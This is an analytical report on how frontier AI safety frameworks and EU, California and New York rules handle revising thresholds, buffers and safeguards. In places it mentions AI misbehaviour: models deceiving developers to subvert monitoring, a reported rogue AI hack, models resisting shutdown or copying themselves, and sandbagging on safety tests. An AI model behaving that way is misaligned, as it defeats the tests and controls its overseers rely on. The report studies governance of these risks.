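# Do frontier AI safety frameworks state what evidence would revise them?

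## What a safety framework is and what it means to state revision evidence

A safety framework is a policy that sets out how an AI developer will deal with catastrophic risk from its most capable models. It describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests the developer will run to find them, and the protections required if it finds them. Catastrophic means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the standard Anthropic (2023) used in the first such policy. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework.

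All three companies wrote from the start that they expected to change these texts as they learned more. That statement alone does not specify which findings would show that a threshold is set in the wrong place or that a belief behind it is false.

### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR set out the proposal publicly in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A developer would say in advance which abilities it could not yet handle safely, test for them, and stop scaling up its models if they gained those abilities before the protections were ready. METR hoped this would suit both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, since both could agree to act on the test results. It added that the approach works if the evaluations are accurate enough.

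Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. Anthropic credits ARC Evals with the approach. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came in May 2024.

Later that May, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. Their commitments, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), include thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Of these, Magic and NVIDIA were not among the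 first sixteen signatories. METR does not list six companies that were: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

### From threat to decision

Google DeepMind's first framework is short, and one of its cyber thresholds is enough to show how the parts connect.

The framework starts with a threat, meaning a route by which a model could lead to severe harm. For cyberattack, Google DeepMind asked what minimum abilities a model would need to lead to such harm. The answer is the *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold when it can carry out opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations with no human help.

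That is a description in words, so the developer needs tests to stand in for it. These range from multiple-choice questions to long practical tasks. In 2023, Anthropic set the mark for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help at success on half of the listed tasks. Testers also have to draw out everything a model can do, because a model with safety training may refuse a dangerous request that it could carry out.

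Serious tests take time, so developers run them at intervals. They set these intervals partly by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. In 2023, OpenAI planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic chose to test at every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and better tools. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

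A model could pass the capability threshold unnoticed between two rounds of testing. Developers therefore set an *alert threshold*, a lower test result that triggers a closer examination before the model reaches the capability threshold. The gap between the two thresholds is the *safety buffer*.

If a model becomes dangerous at effective compute D, the sixfold buffer Anthropic aimed for puts the alert at D/6. In the worst case, a model is just under D/6 at one round of tests and doesn't trigger the alert. By the next round, its effective compute has grown fourfold to just under two-thirds of D, and it passes the alert test with about a third of D still to go. Google DeepMind wanted tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a factor of six of the threshold, and it planned to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute. In the worst case on that schedule, a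 model reaches the next round just short of D. Both calculations rely on the guess that a given rise in effective compute brings a roughly predictable rise in the dangerous ability.

A framework also sets out safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others limit what users can get out of a deployed model through trained refusals, filters, monitoring, or access for vetted customers only. When a model passes the alert tests, the company must decide whether it may continue developing or deploying it. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that if safeguards were not ready, it would pause the work or take further steps, such as running more precise tests. For some deployments, it also planned a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use.

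Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, relies much more on arguments of this kind. It also commits the company to publishing, every three to six months, a *Risk Report* that assesses the combined risk from its models and whether the benefits justify that risk.

The last element is governance, which covers who makes these decisions, who checks them, and who may change the rules. In Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A framework's *revision clause* is the passage on when, why and by whom it may be changed. A developer can specify in detail who may change the framework but say almost nothing about why.

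All of this rests on *key assumptions*, beliefs about the world that must be true for the framework to work. The guess about effective compute is one. Developers seldom label these assumptions, but a reader can find some in the rationales OpenAI printed beside each threshold in 2023. For example, OpenAI left the discovery of software vulnerabilities out of the lowest level of its cyber scale. OpenAI reasoned that the harm at that stage comes from building and deploying an attack rather than from finding the flaw.

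### Two kinds of evidence

Take Google DeepMind's cyber threshold again, with two invented cases.

In the first, a new model goes through its scheduled tests in April. It breaks into several practice networks unaided and passes the alert threshold. The company examines it more closely, concludes that it is near the capability threshold, and holds back release until the safeguards are ready. The test result is *classification evidence*, meaning evidence about which side of a threshold a model falls on. The framework worked as intended, so neither the threshold nor anything else in it needs to change.

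In the second, a model fails the alert test in January, and the company clears it until April. The company then learns from a customer's logs that by early March, after some fine-tuning and with better tools, the same model can run whole attacks by itself. The buffer was meant to last three months but lasted less than two. The company has again learned something about the model, which has plainly crossed the line. But it has also learned that the buffer was too small, and it has reason to doubt its clearance of every other model that it cleared by the same test. That makes the finding *revision evidence*, a sign that a threshold, safeguard or assumption in the framework is wrong and should change.

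In the second case, the capability threshold may be well placed. The failure was in the alert threshold, the interval, or the guess that connected them. A company that responded only by locking down that model would have dealt with its classification without correcting whichever of these failed.

Revision evidence can also come from outside model testing. Suppose criminals began turning newly found software flaws into working attacks within minutes, using cheap and widely available tools. Finding the flaws would then be the hard part, and OpenAI's reason for leaving out flaw discovery would no longer hold, regardless of how any OpenAI model had scored. Evidence about other companies can count too. Under METR's original proposal, a developer that judged its rivals' scaling unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies might, in some scenarios, continue past its own limits. It would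 have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

The line between classification evidence and revision evidence is not always clear. In 2023 Anthropic defined dangerous help with weapons relative to what people could already get from sources such as search engines and textbooks. (It excluded the spread of other companies' language models from this baseline, to avoid a race to the bottom.) If society's defences improved, or the information spread anyway, a model could drop to a lower safety level without any change to the policy. Evidence of those developments would be classification evidence, because the threshold already accounts for them. Evidence counts as revision evidence only if the policy's text has to change in response, wherever the evidence comes from.

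### Grading a revision clause

Revision clauses differ a good deal in how much they commit a developer to. The six-step scale below was created for this report, and no developer or regulator uses it. The sample wording is invented, and every example is about the safety buffer so that only the grade varies.

| Grade | What the developer has written about revision | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | (none) |
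| 1 | Only that the text may change | We may update this policy as we learn more. |
| 2 | A review by the calendar | We will review this policy every year. |
| 3 | A general ground | We will revise this policy if we doubt that the buffer is adequate. |
| 4 | A named observation | We will revise this policy if a model goes from below the alert threshold to above the capability threshold between two rounds of tests. |
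| 5 | A named observation and the change that follows | If that happens, we will halve the interval between rounds before training resumes. |

METR found some kind of update policy in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine. Grade 0 should therefore be rare for a whole document, and the interesting differences are among the higher grades. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the framework as a "living document", which by itself is grade 1. A promise to review a text "periodically" is also grade 1, because it sets no date. OpenAI's 2023 framework also made a team responsible for keeping the risk levels appropriate in view of developments in frontier models, which is grade 3 because it gives a general ground for revision.

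Even the first framework, which Anthropic wrote in 2023, reached grade 5. It said that if a model passed an alert test before the next level of safeguards was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test proved overcautious, with a buffer of more than sixfold and a model nowhere near danger, Anthropic would build new tests and amend the policy before resuming training. If the model had already overshot the next safety level during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them. It would then hold a post-mortem and amend the policy to prevent a recurrence, for example by testing more often. The second provision is looser, since more frequent testing is only an example, but both pair an observation with a consequence.

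These two provisions also show why the grade should be accompanied by two further questions. One is which part of the framework the clause covers. Both of Anthropic's provisions concern the tests and their timing. Neither states what finding would show that the capability threshold is in the wrong place or that the safeguards are the wrong ones. A framework can have grade 5 for its tests and grade 1 for everything else, and a single grade for the document would hide that difference.

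Evidence can loosen a policy, as the overcautious test does, or tighten it, as the overshoot does. A developer that names only evidence for loosening has listed reasons to relax and none to tighten. If it names only evidence for tightening, it has no stated way to drop a precaution that turns out to be useless, and will probably drop it anyway for reasons nobody wrote down. Anthropic's 2023 policy also had a much broader loosening provision. If a reckless actor such as a rogue state were scaling towards imminent global catastrophe, Anthropic could envisage substantially relaxing its restrictions, in consultation with governments and with the case made public as far as possible.

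A policy can get a high grade without being good, because a developer could attach a precise trigger to something trivial or choose one that will never occur. Some useful rules also get no credit on this scale. In 2023, for example, OpenAI required anyone inside the company who proposed a change to its framework to summarise the evidence for and against it. That is a sensible rule about how to argue for a revision, but outsiders can't learn from it what would call for one.

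### Learning or convenience

A developer might raise its cyber threshold a month before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one. It might do this because its researchers found that models at the old level gave attackers no practical help, or because the safeguards were late and the release date was fixed. The new text and the announcement could be identical in either case. If the earlier version had named the finding that would justify a higher threshold, an outsider could at least ask to see that finding. Otherwise, the only account of what counts as a good reason is the one the company gives when it wants the change.

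*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of successive framework versions, defines a *material change* as one that alters a commitment's scope, threshold, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. A material change is a *silent change* if the developer's own account of the revision does not identify it. The surest remedy for silent changes is a *redline*, a marked copy that shows every difference between two versions. But Zhu points out that a redline does not show which differences are material or in which direction they change a commitment. It also does not give reasons for the changes, and a company that gives reasons afterwards has had time to choose them.

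Naming revision evidence in advance does not remove the problem, because the company usually still judges for itself whether the observation has occurred, as Anthropic would have judged whether its own test was overcautious. Nor can anyone list every surprise in advance. In 2023 Anthropic described its system as partly "building the airplane while flying it", and OpenAI called its own thresholds speculative. A change made on grounds that nobody foresaw may be entirely right, but it requires more trust than one made on grounds the developer had already published.

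Neither of the founding texts asked developers to state what evidence would revise their frameworks. METR wanted developers to name the specific observations that would indicate further scaling was unsafe, which is classification evidence, but it asked only that changes to the policy itself not be "rushed or opaque". The Seoul signatories promised to explain changes to their approach publicly after deciding on them. They came closer by also promising to explain how they had arrived at their thresholds, because someone who knows the reasons for a threshold can often work out what evidence would show it to be in the wrong place.

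## What EU, California and New York law asks about revising a framework

Lawmakers have since gone a little further than METR or the Seoul signatories. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes any criteria that trigger updates. New York has copied that wording. The European Union's code of practice lists grounds for reassessing a framework and requires developers to state, for each model, what would invalidate the justification for releasing it.

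### California: "any criteria that trigger updates"

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies in full to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe ten things, the sixth of which is how the developer approaches "revisiting and updating the frontier AI framework, including any criteria that trigger updates".

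The list covers "any" update triggers, so a developer that has none has nothing to describe and can probably comply by writing that it reviews the framework once a year. The clause doesn't require anyone to adopt a trigger, but it does seem to rule out keeping one secret. If a company's internal rule is to reopen its cyber threshold after two missed alerts, the published framework ought to include that rule. The law makes an exception for redactions necessary to protect things like trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but the company must then describe what kind of material it removed and why.

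The clause also doesn't specify what counts as a criterion. A new edition of an industry standard would qualify, even though it isn't evidence that a threshold is in the wrong place.

The other revision duties are triggered by a date or by a change the developer has already made. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Under the statute, that period starts only when the developer modifies its framework. A summary in the National Law Review describes the framework as "updated within 30 days of any material change", which could suggest that outside events also start the period. Zhu points out that the law doesn't define "material modification" and that it requires developers to justify a change but not to list what changed.

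The justification still has some value because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that raises its cyber threshold because its safeguards are late risks a penalty if it gives new research as the reason. The false statement would be hard to prove, though, since a company with a release date to meet may well have some research to cite.

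There is also an awkward incentive. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A precise trigger is therefore a promise that the state can enforce, whereas "we review this document periodically" is almost impossible to break. A cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer sentence. (The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue that brings a company under the law, so this may not weigh much in practice.)

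Accidents don't trigger a revision under SB 53 either. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the law doesn't tie that report to a review of the framework. The law also defines these incidents narrowly. Most of the definition covers incidents that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers only a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI.

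### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act repeats most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same clause on update triggers, the same yearly review and the same 30-day justification. (Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.)

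California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each item on the list, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle it. New York's wording gives a regulator some basis for rejecting a one-line revision clause, but it doesn't require a developer with no revision criteria to create them.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements, for example on what a developer must disclose after a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad and suggests the department may seek a leading role in AI like the one it has had in cybersecurity. The office could plausibly use this authority to specify what counts as an adequate update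 criterion. SB 53 contains no such general rulemaking power.

### The EU code: grounds for reassessment

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. These companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Google and OpenAI agreed to the code, while Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The details below therefore apply only to companies that signed.

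The code's safety and security chapter requires a framework to describe the process for updating it. This is weaker than California's wording, because a process can consist entirely of who drafts and who approves changes. A stronger, separate provision requires a signatory to assess its framework every 12 months from when it places its model on the market, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to the framework, has been or will be materially undermined.

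The code gives examples of such grounds. One is a change in how the company develops models that could foreseeably make the risk from them unacceptable. Another is a material change in the risk itself, perhaps because safeguards have become less effective or a model has gained new capabilities. Serious incidents and near misses also count, including those involving similar models from other companies, if they are likely to indicate that the risk from one of the company's own models is unacceptable. If a rival's model carried out a hack that harmed nobody, a signatory could therefore have to reassess its own framework, whereas California's law has no comparable provision.

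In the assessment, the signatory considers whether its framework suits the risks now and over the next 12 months. It also records any lapses in following the framework and the reasons for them. The signatory should make any needed update without undue delay and include a changelog that describes how and why the text changed. It must give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, unredacted access to the update within five business days of approving it. The code doesn't specify which findings should lead to which changes.

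The chapter also requires signatories to estimate, for each risk with defined tiers, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They must justify the estimate, including the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. This requirement is more relevant to revision evidence than its wording suggests, because if a company forecasts 2028 and the model arrives in 2026, at least one of those assumptions has probably failed. Nothing in the two state laws comes as close to making developers write down their key assumptions.

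The code also covers the safety buffer, which it calls a "safety margin". According to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, this margin must account for possible capability gains after an assessment and for the limits of the assessment itself, such as how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The company in the earlier example, whose three-month buffer lasted less than two months, would have to account for that failure when setting its next margin.

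### Conditions that would undo the case for a model

The most demanding provision concerns individual models. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must prepare a report for the AI Office that justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold". If one of these conditions occurs, the signatory must update the report and repeat the full risk assessment. The AI Office can let a signatory acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the signatory must still state these conditions in an interim report without delay.

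Suppose a company argues that its model is safe to release because it cannot run a whole cyberattack unaided. The company might state that this argument would fail if users built tools that let the model do so, which would be classification evidence about one model. It might instead state that the argument would fail if its tests stopped predicting what models do outside the laboratory. That would be revision evidence, because the fault would lie in the company's method.

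The code doesn't separate these two kinds of condition, so a signatory could comply by listing only the first. The second kind appears elsewhere in the code, where the grounds for updating a model report include developments that materially undermine the external validity of the tests, meaning how well their results carry over to the real world.

The public may never see any of this, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate the risks. A model report's summary has to include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards, but not the conditions. An official at the AI Office could therefore check whether a condition had been met, but an outside researcher could do so only if the company had published the condition.

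### Before the change or after it

To apply the six-step scale to a legal duty, the table uses the weakest text or practice that would satisfy the duty.

| Duty | Law | Stated in advance or explained afterwards? | Lowest grade that complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe how the framework gets updated, including any trigger criteria | California, New York | In advance, if the developer has criteria | 2 |
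| Review the framework every year | California, New York | In advance, but only the date | 2 |
| Publish a changed framework with a justification within 30 days | California, New York | Afterwards | 0 |
| Describe the process for updating the framework | EU code | In advance, but only the process | 1 |
| Assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner on reasonable grounds | EU code | In advance, though the grounds are in the code | 3 |
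| Keep a changelog and give the AI Office access within five business days | EU code | Afterwards | 0 |
| State the conditions that would undo the case for a model | EU code | In advance | 4, for one model |

Some of these grades are debatable. The trigger clause gets a 2 because both state laws already require a yearly review, so the least a developer could truthfully describe is a scheduled review. The EU's early assessment gets a 3 even though a signatory doesn't have to repeat the grounds in its own framework. The last row gets a 4 because the code treats each condition as something that can materialise, and a condition like "if we lose confidence in our safeguards" arguably can't.

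None of the duties requires grade 5. A developer can comply with all three texts without committing to a particular change in response to a particular finding. Anthropic made such a commitment for its tests in 2023, though no law required it.

### Evidence that would revise the laws

Legislators face the same problem with their own thresholds. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review recent evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and to recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. That is a grade 2 arrangement, and the legislature would still have to act on the advice. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped both provisions to address opposition, according to an analysis by the California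 Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's office will publish an annual report from 2028 with any recommended updates to the act.

The people who led the drafting of the EU chapter say, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's copy, that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years, and suggested remedies that included updating it. They also recommended regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. This is only advice to the Commission, but the drafters name an assumption, an observation that would undermine it and a possible response. None of the three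 texts requires that much of a developer.

### Enforcement so far

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and there seem to be no reports of a suit as of early December. New York's act, which isn't in force yet, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In the EU, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, with powers that include requesting information and recalling models.

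Both state laws could also face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine cites an executive order from President Trump directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws deemed to obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Even if a developer published a precise trigger, California does not require an independent check on whether it has occurred. The state has created a scheme for accredited auditors, but developers do not have to use one (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification by 16 November. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate compliance documents for these laws, so it may also matter which document a regulator would enforce. OpenAI (2026) describes its version as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework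 to specific legal obligations.

California has yet to settle how much detail to expect from a framework. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists this among the design choices at the start of implementation that will affect how the state manages AI risk for years, along with which companies to cover and how to triage incident information. According to the report, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. To do so, officials need something specific to check. For example, an official with access to the test results could establish whether a model went from below the alert threshold to above the capability threshold between two rounds of tests. If the framework promises only a yearly review, the official can check little more than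 whether the review took place.

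## What the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind texts say would change them

The texts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain a few triggers for revision, which concern things like alert thresholds, the security around a model's weights, and what rival companies release. None of the three companies names a finding that would show that a capability threshold is in the wrong place.

The grades below apply to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective 8 July 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published on 17 April 2026. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so its wording can go out of date quickly. OpenAI has two texts. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own safety policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU.

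OpenAI is replacing version 2. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company thinks version 2 no longer fits the systems it is building. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it contains, tests and monitors its models. As of early December, OpenAI seems not to have published a successor to version 2, so that is still the text outsiders can hold it to.

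### Clauses that cover a whole document

Anthropic makes the vaguest general promise of the three. The company says it will "continually update" its policy as it learns more about AI and its risks, improves its safety measures, and gains experience in an industry where other developers' actions matter too. This promise is grade 1 because it names no condition that could go unmet.

Under the policy, Anthropic regularly reviews its implementation, and about once a year it commissions an outside party to check whether it followed the main procedures. That check focuses on procedure, "not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could find the company fully compliant even if a threshold is set at the wrong level. Anthropic publishes each new version of the policy on or before the day it takes effect and records the differences in a change log. California law would allow it 30 days to publish.

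Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. This is close to the EU code's wording and receives a grade 3. The review draws on the company's record of following the framework, research, information shared through industry forums, and test results. Afterwards, Google DeepMind "may" update its list of risks, capability thresholds, tests or safeguards, but it does not commit to changing the thresholds even if the review finds them inadequate.

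OpenAI gives its lawyers a larger role. Its governance framework has the legal department oversee changes and decide which are necessary, though seven officers or groups, including the head of preparedness, can propose them. A yearly assessment considers factors such as changes in the law, new model capabilities, new safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The framework lists these as topics to consider but doesn't say what findings would lead to a revision, so it also gets a grade 3. The assessment must also review the factors themselves, which neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind promises to do with its own grounds for revision.

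The governance framework derives from the Preparedness Framework, though. When OpenAI announced the governance framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The top cyber level is nearly identical in both texts, so OpenAI would have to correct any mistake in it in both documents.

### Which risks count

OpenAI applies five criteria to decide which dangerous abilities its Preparedness Framework tracks:

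- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would be catastrophic, by nearly the same standard that Anthropic set in 2023.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm in that way with the tools of, for example, 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can stop it.

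OpenAI reviews the list periodically or when it learns "significant new information". That phrase alone would be a weak grade 3, but the criteria let a reader work out what information would be significant. For example, if good defences against some attack became available, the attack might no longer count as irremediable, and OpenAI would have a reason to stop tracking it.

The second criterion is an odd ground for revision, because an ability could stop qualifying for tracking even if its risk were as large as before. This would happen if OpenAI found that its tests for the ability no longer predicted real harm and it couldn't build better ones. OpenAI could then move the ability to its "Research Categories", a list of areas it studies without full tracking. Nuclear weapons are on that list, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

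This second list contains one of the more specific revision clauses in any of the texts. The clause covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and get resources in ways that add up to severe harm. OpenAI's listed response is to make this a tracked category. The observation is fairly concrete, and the response would change the framework's main list of risks. The clause gets a 4 rather than a 5 because OpenAI labels everything in the response column a "potential response".

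### Where the thresholds sit

Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards will then be necessary. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, in whatever form suits the evidence at the time. This avoids tying the company to a test that may be obsolete in a year. But without a fixed pass mark, a surprising result contradicts nothing definite, because a developer can usually adjust its argument to fit the result. Anthropic recognises part of this problem. It notes that developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly, and it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

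Still, a company could say what evidence would make it revise its framework without specifying any tests. For example, it could commit to revisiting a threshold if a model it had judged to be safely below that threshold contributed to serious harm. Anthropic expects its recommendations to "evolve significantly" and hopes they will become more specific, but it gives no such condition.

The baselines in the thresholds also affect what would count as evidence for revising the frameworks. OpenAI measures a model's help to would-be weapon makers against the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, if freely available models spread dangerous knowledge widely, a new model would still cross the threshold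 even if it added nothing to what people could already get. A company that thought this unreasonable would have to amend its text or rely on a clause about rivals. Fixed baselines therefore make some changes in the world count as evidence for revision, when a moving baseline would already have accounted for them.

Google DeepMind comes closest to publishing its key assumptions. It recommends a security level for each capability threshold, using a scale for protecting model weights from the research organisation RAND, and gives a reason for each choice. It recommends a fairly modest level for cyberattack because it thinks automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model. It recommends a higher level for models that accelerate AI research, but not the most expensive protections. It expects the acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into researchers'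 work, which would make stolen weights less useful on their own.

Each of these reasons can be tested. If thieves reproduced most of the acceleration with the weights alone, the case against stronger security would fail. If defenders needed months to fix the flaws that a stolen model could exploit in a day, the case for modest cyber security would look weak. Google DeepMind doesn't promise to revise anything if either happens, but outsiders could use its stated reasons to argue that it should.

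Some thresholds are openly provisional. Google DeepMind calls its threshold for harmful manipulation exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, and OpenAI's governance framework has an almost identical warning. These warnings are still only grade 1.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for models that automate AI research is the most precisely worded in these texts. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research.

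Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models. The three-generation requirement stops a single unusually good release from setting the baseline, and excluding AI's help stops the threshold from rising as AI does more of the work. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster acceleration.

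Because progress compounds, doubling its rate means squaring the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, so the threshold is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A year of 40-fold growth would be about 1.7 times the normal rate (ln 40 / ln 9), below the threshold.

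These numbers are illustrative, but they show roughly how demanding the test is. If computing power keeps growing 3-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold instead of 3-fold for overall growth to reach 81-fold. Since 27 = 3³, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. An AI that only doubled that pace would produce 3 × 9 = 27-fold growth overall, which is one and a half times the normal rate. Anthropic also cautions that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

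Version 3.4 also covers a case in which computing power stops growing, so that effective compute would rise only 3-fold in a year without AI's help. With AI's help, algorithms improve 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but the total increase is the same 9-fold as in a normal year. Anthropic would not treat this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might well continue rather than accelerate if the slowdown from other causes kept offsetting the speed-up from AI.

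That proviso is a key assumption, and Anthropic deserves credit for stating it, but it could fail suddenly. If computing power returned to 3-fold growth in the example, overall progress would jump to 27-fold without any change in the models. Anthropic doesn't commit to reconsidering the threshold if the offset disappears.

A lot depends on this definition. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold, and the term determines when outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report becomes compulsory. It also determines when Anthropic's two strongest commitments about competitors apply. By moving the threshold, the company would therefore move several other obligations too. Anthropic changed the wording twice in 2026, by its own account after further discussion, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It suggests that earlier or more easily measured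 thresholds might be sensible, without saying what would lead it to add them. (Whether the threshold has already been met is a separate question, about evidence that arrived in 2026.)

The other companies set their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind has one for models whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates, but it gives no number. OpenAI sets its highest threshold at a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, five times the normal rate for a full year would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, growth in effective compute. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts generations of models instead, but its threshold is clearly much higher than Anthropic's.

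OpenAI pairs this speed-up with an alternative, a superhuman research agent, and labels the agent a leading indicator and the speed-up a lagging one. OpenAI doesn't mention that seeing the speed-up first would be good evidence for revision, because it would show that the agent isn't a leading indicator.

### Tests and the safety buffer

Google DeepMind has two clauses on changing its alert thresholds, in opposite directions. It may test more often or adjust the thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the safety buffer is no longer adequate. If a model sets off an alert but proves to be far from the capability threshold, with acceptable risks, Google DeepMind may update the alert threshold as part of its response. This presumably means raising the alert threshold, since the alert went off too early.

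Google DeepMind's clause on false alarms gets a 4 because it describes an event that either happens or doesn't. Its clause on inadequate buffers gets a 3 because it names the rate of progress as evidence but doesn't specify a rate. Google DeepMind would not be obliged to lower the alert threshold even if a buffer ran out early. Anthropic's 2023 provisions on the same two situations got a 5.

OpenAI's Research Categories include another way for tests to fail, sandbagging, where a model performs differently on safety tests than it does in real use. For example, it might hide an ability during testing and show it later. This is the clearest kind of revision evidence because it casts doubt on every result from the same tests. OpenAI's potential response is to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. Either would be a real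 correction to the method, so this clause also scores a 4.

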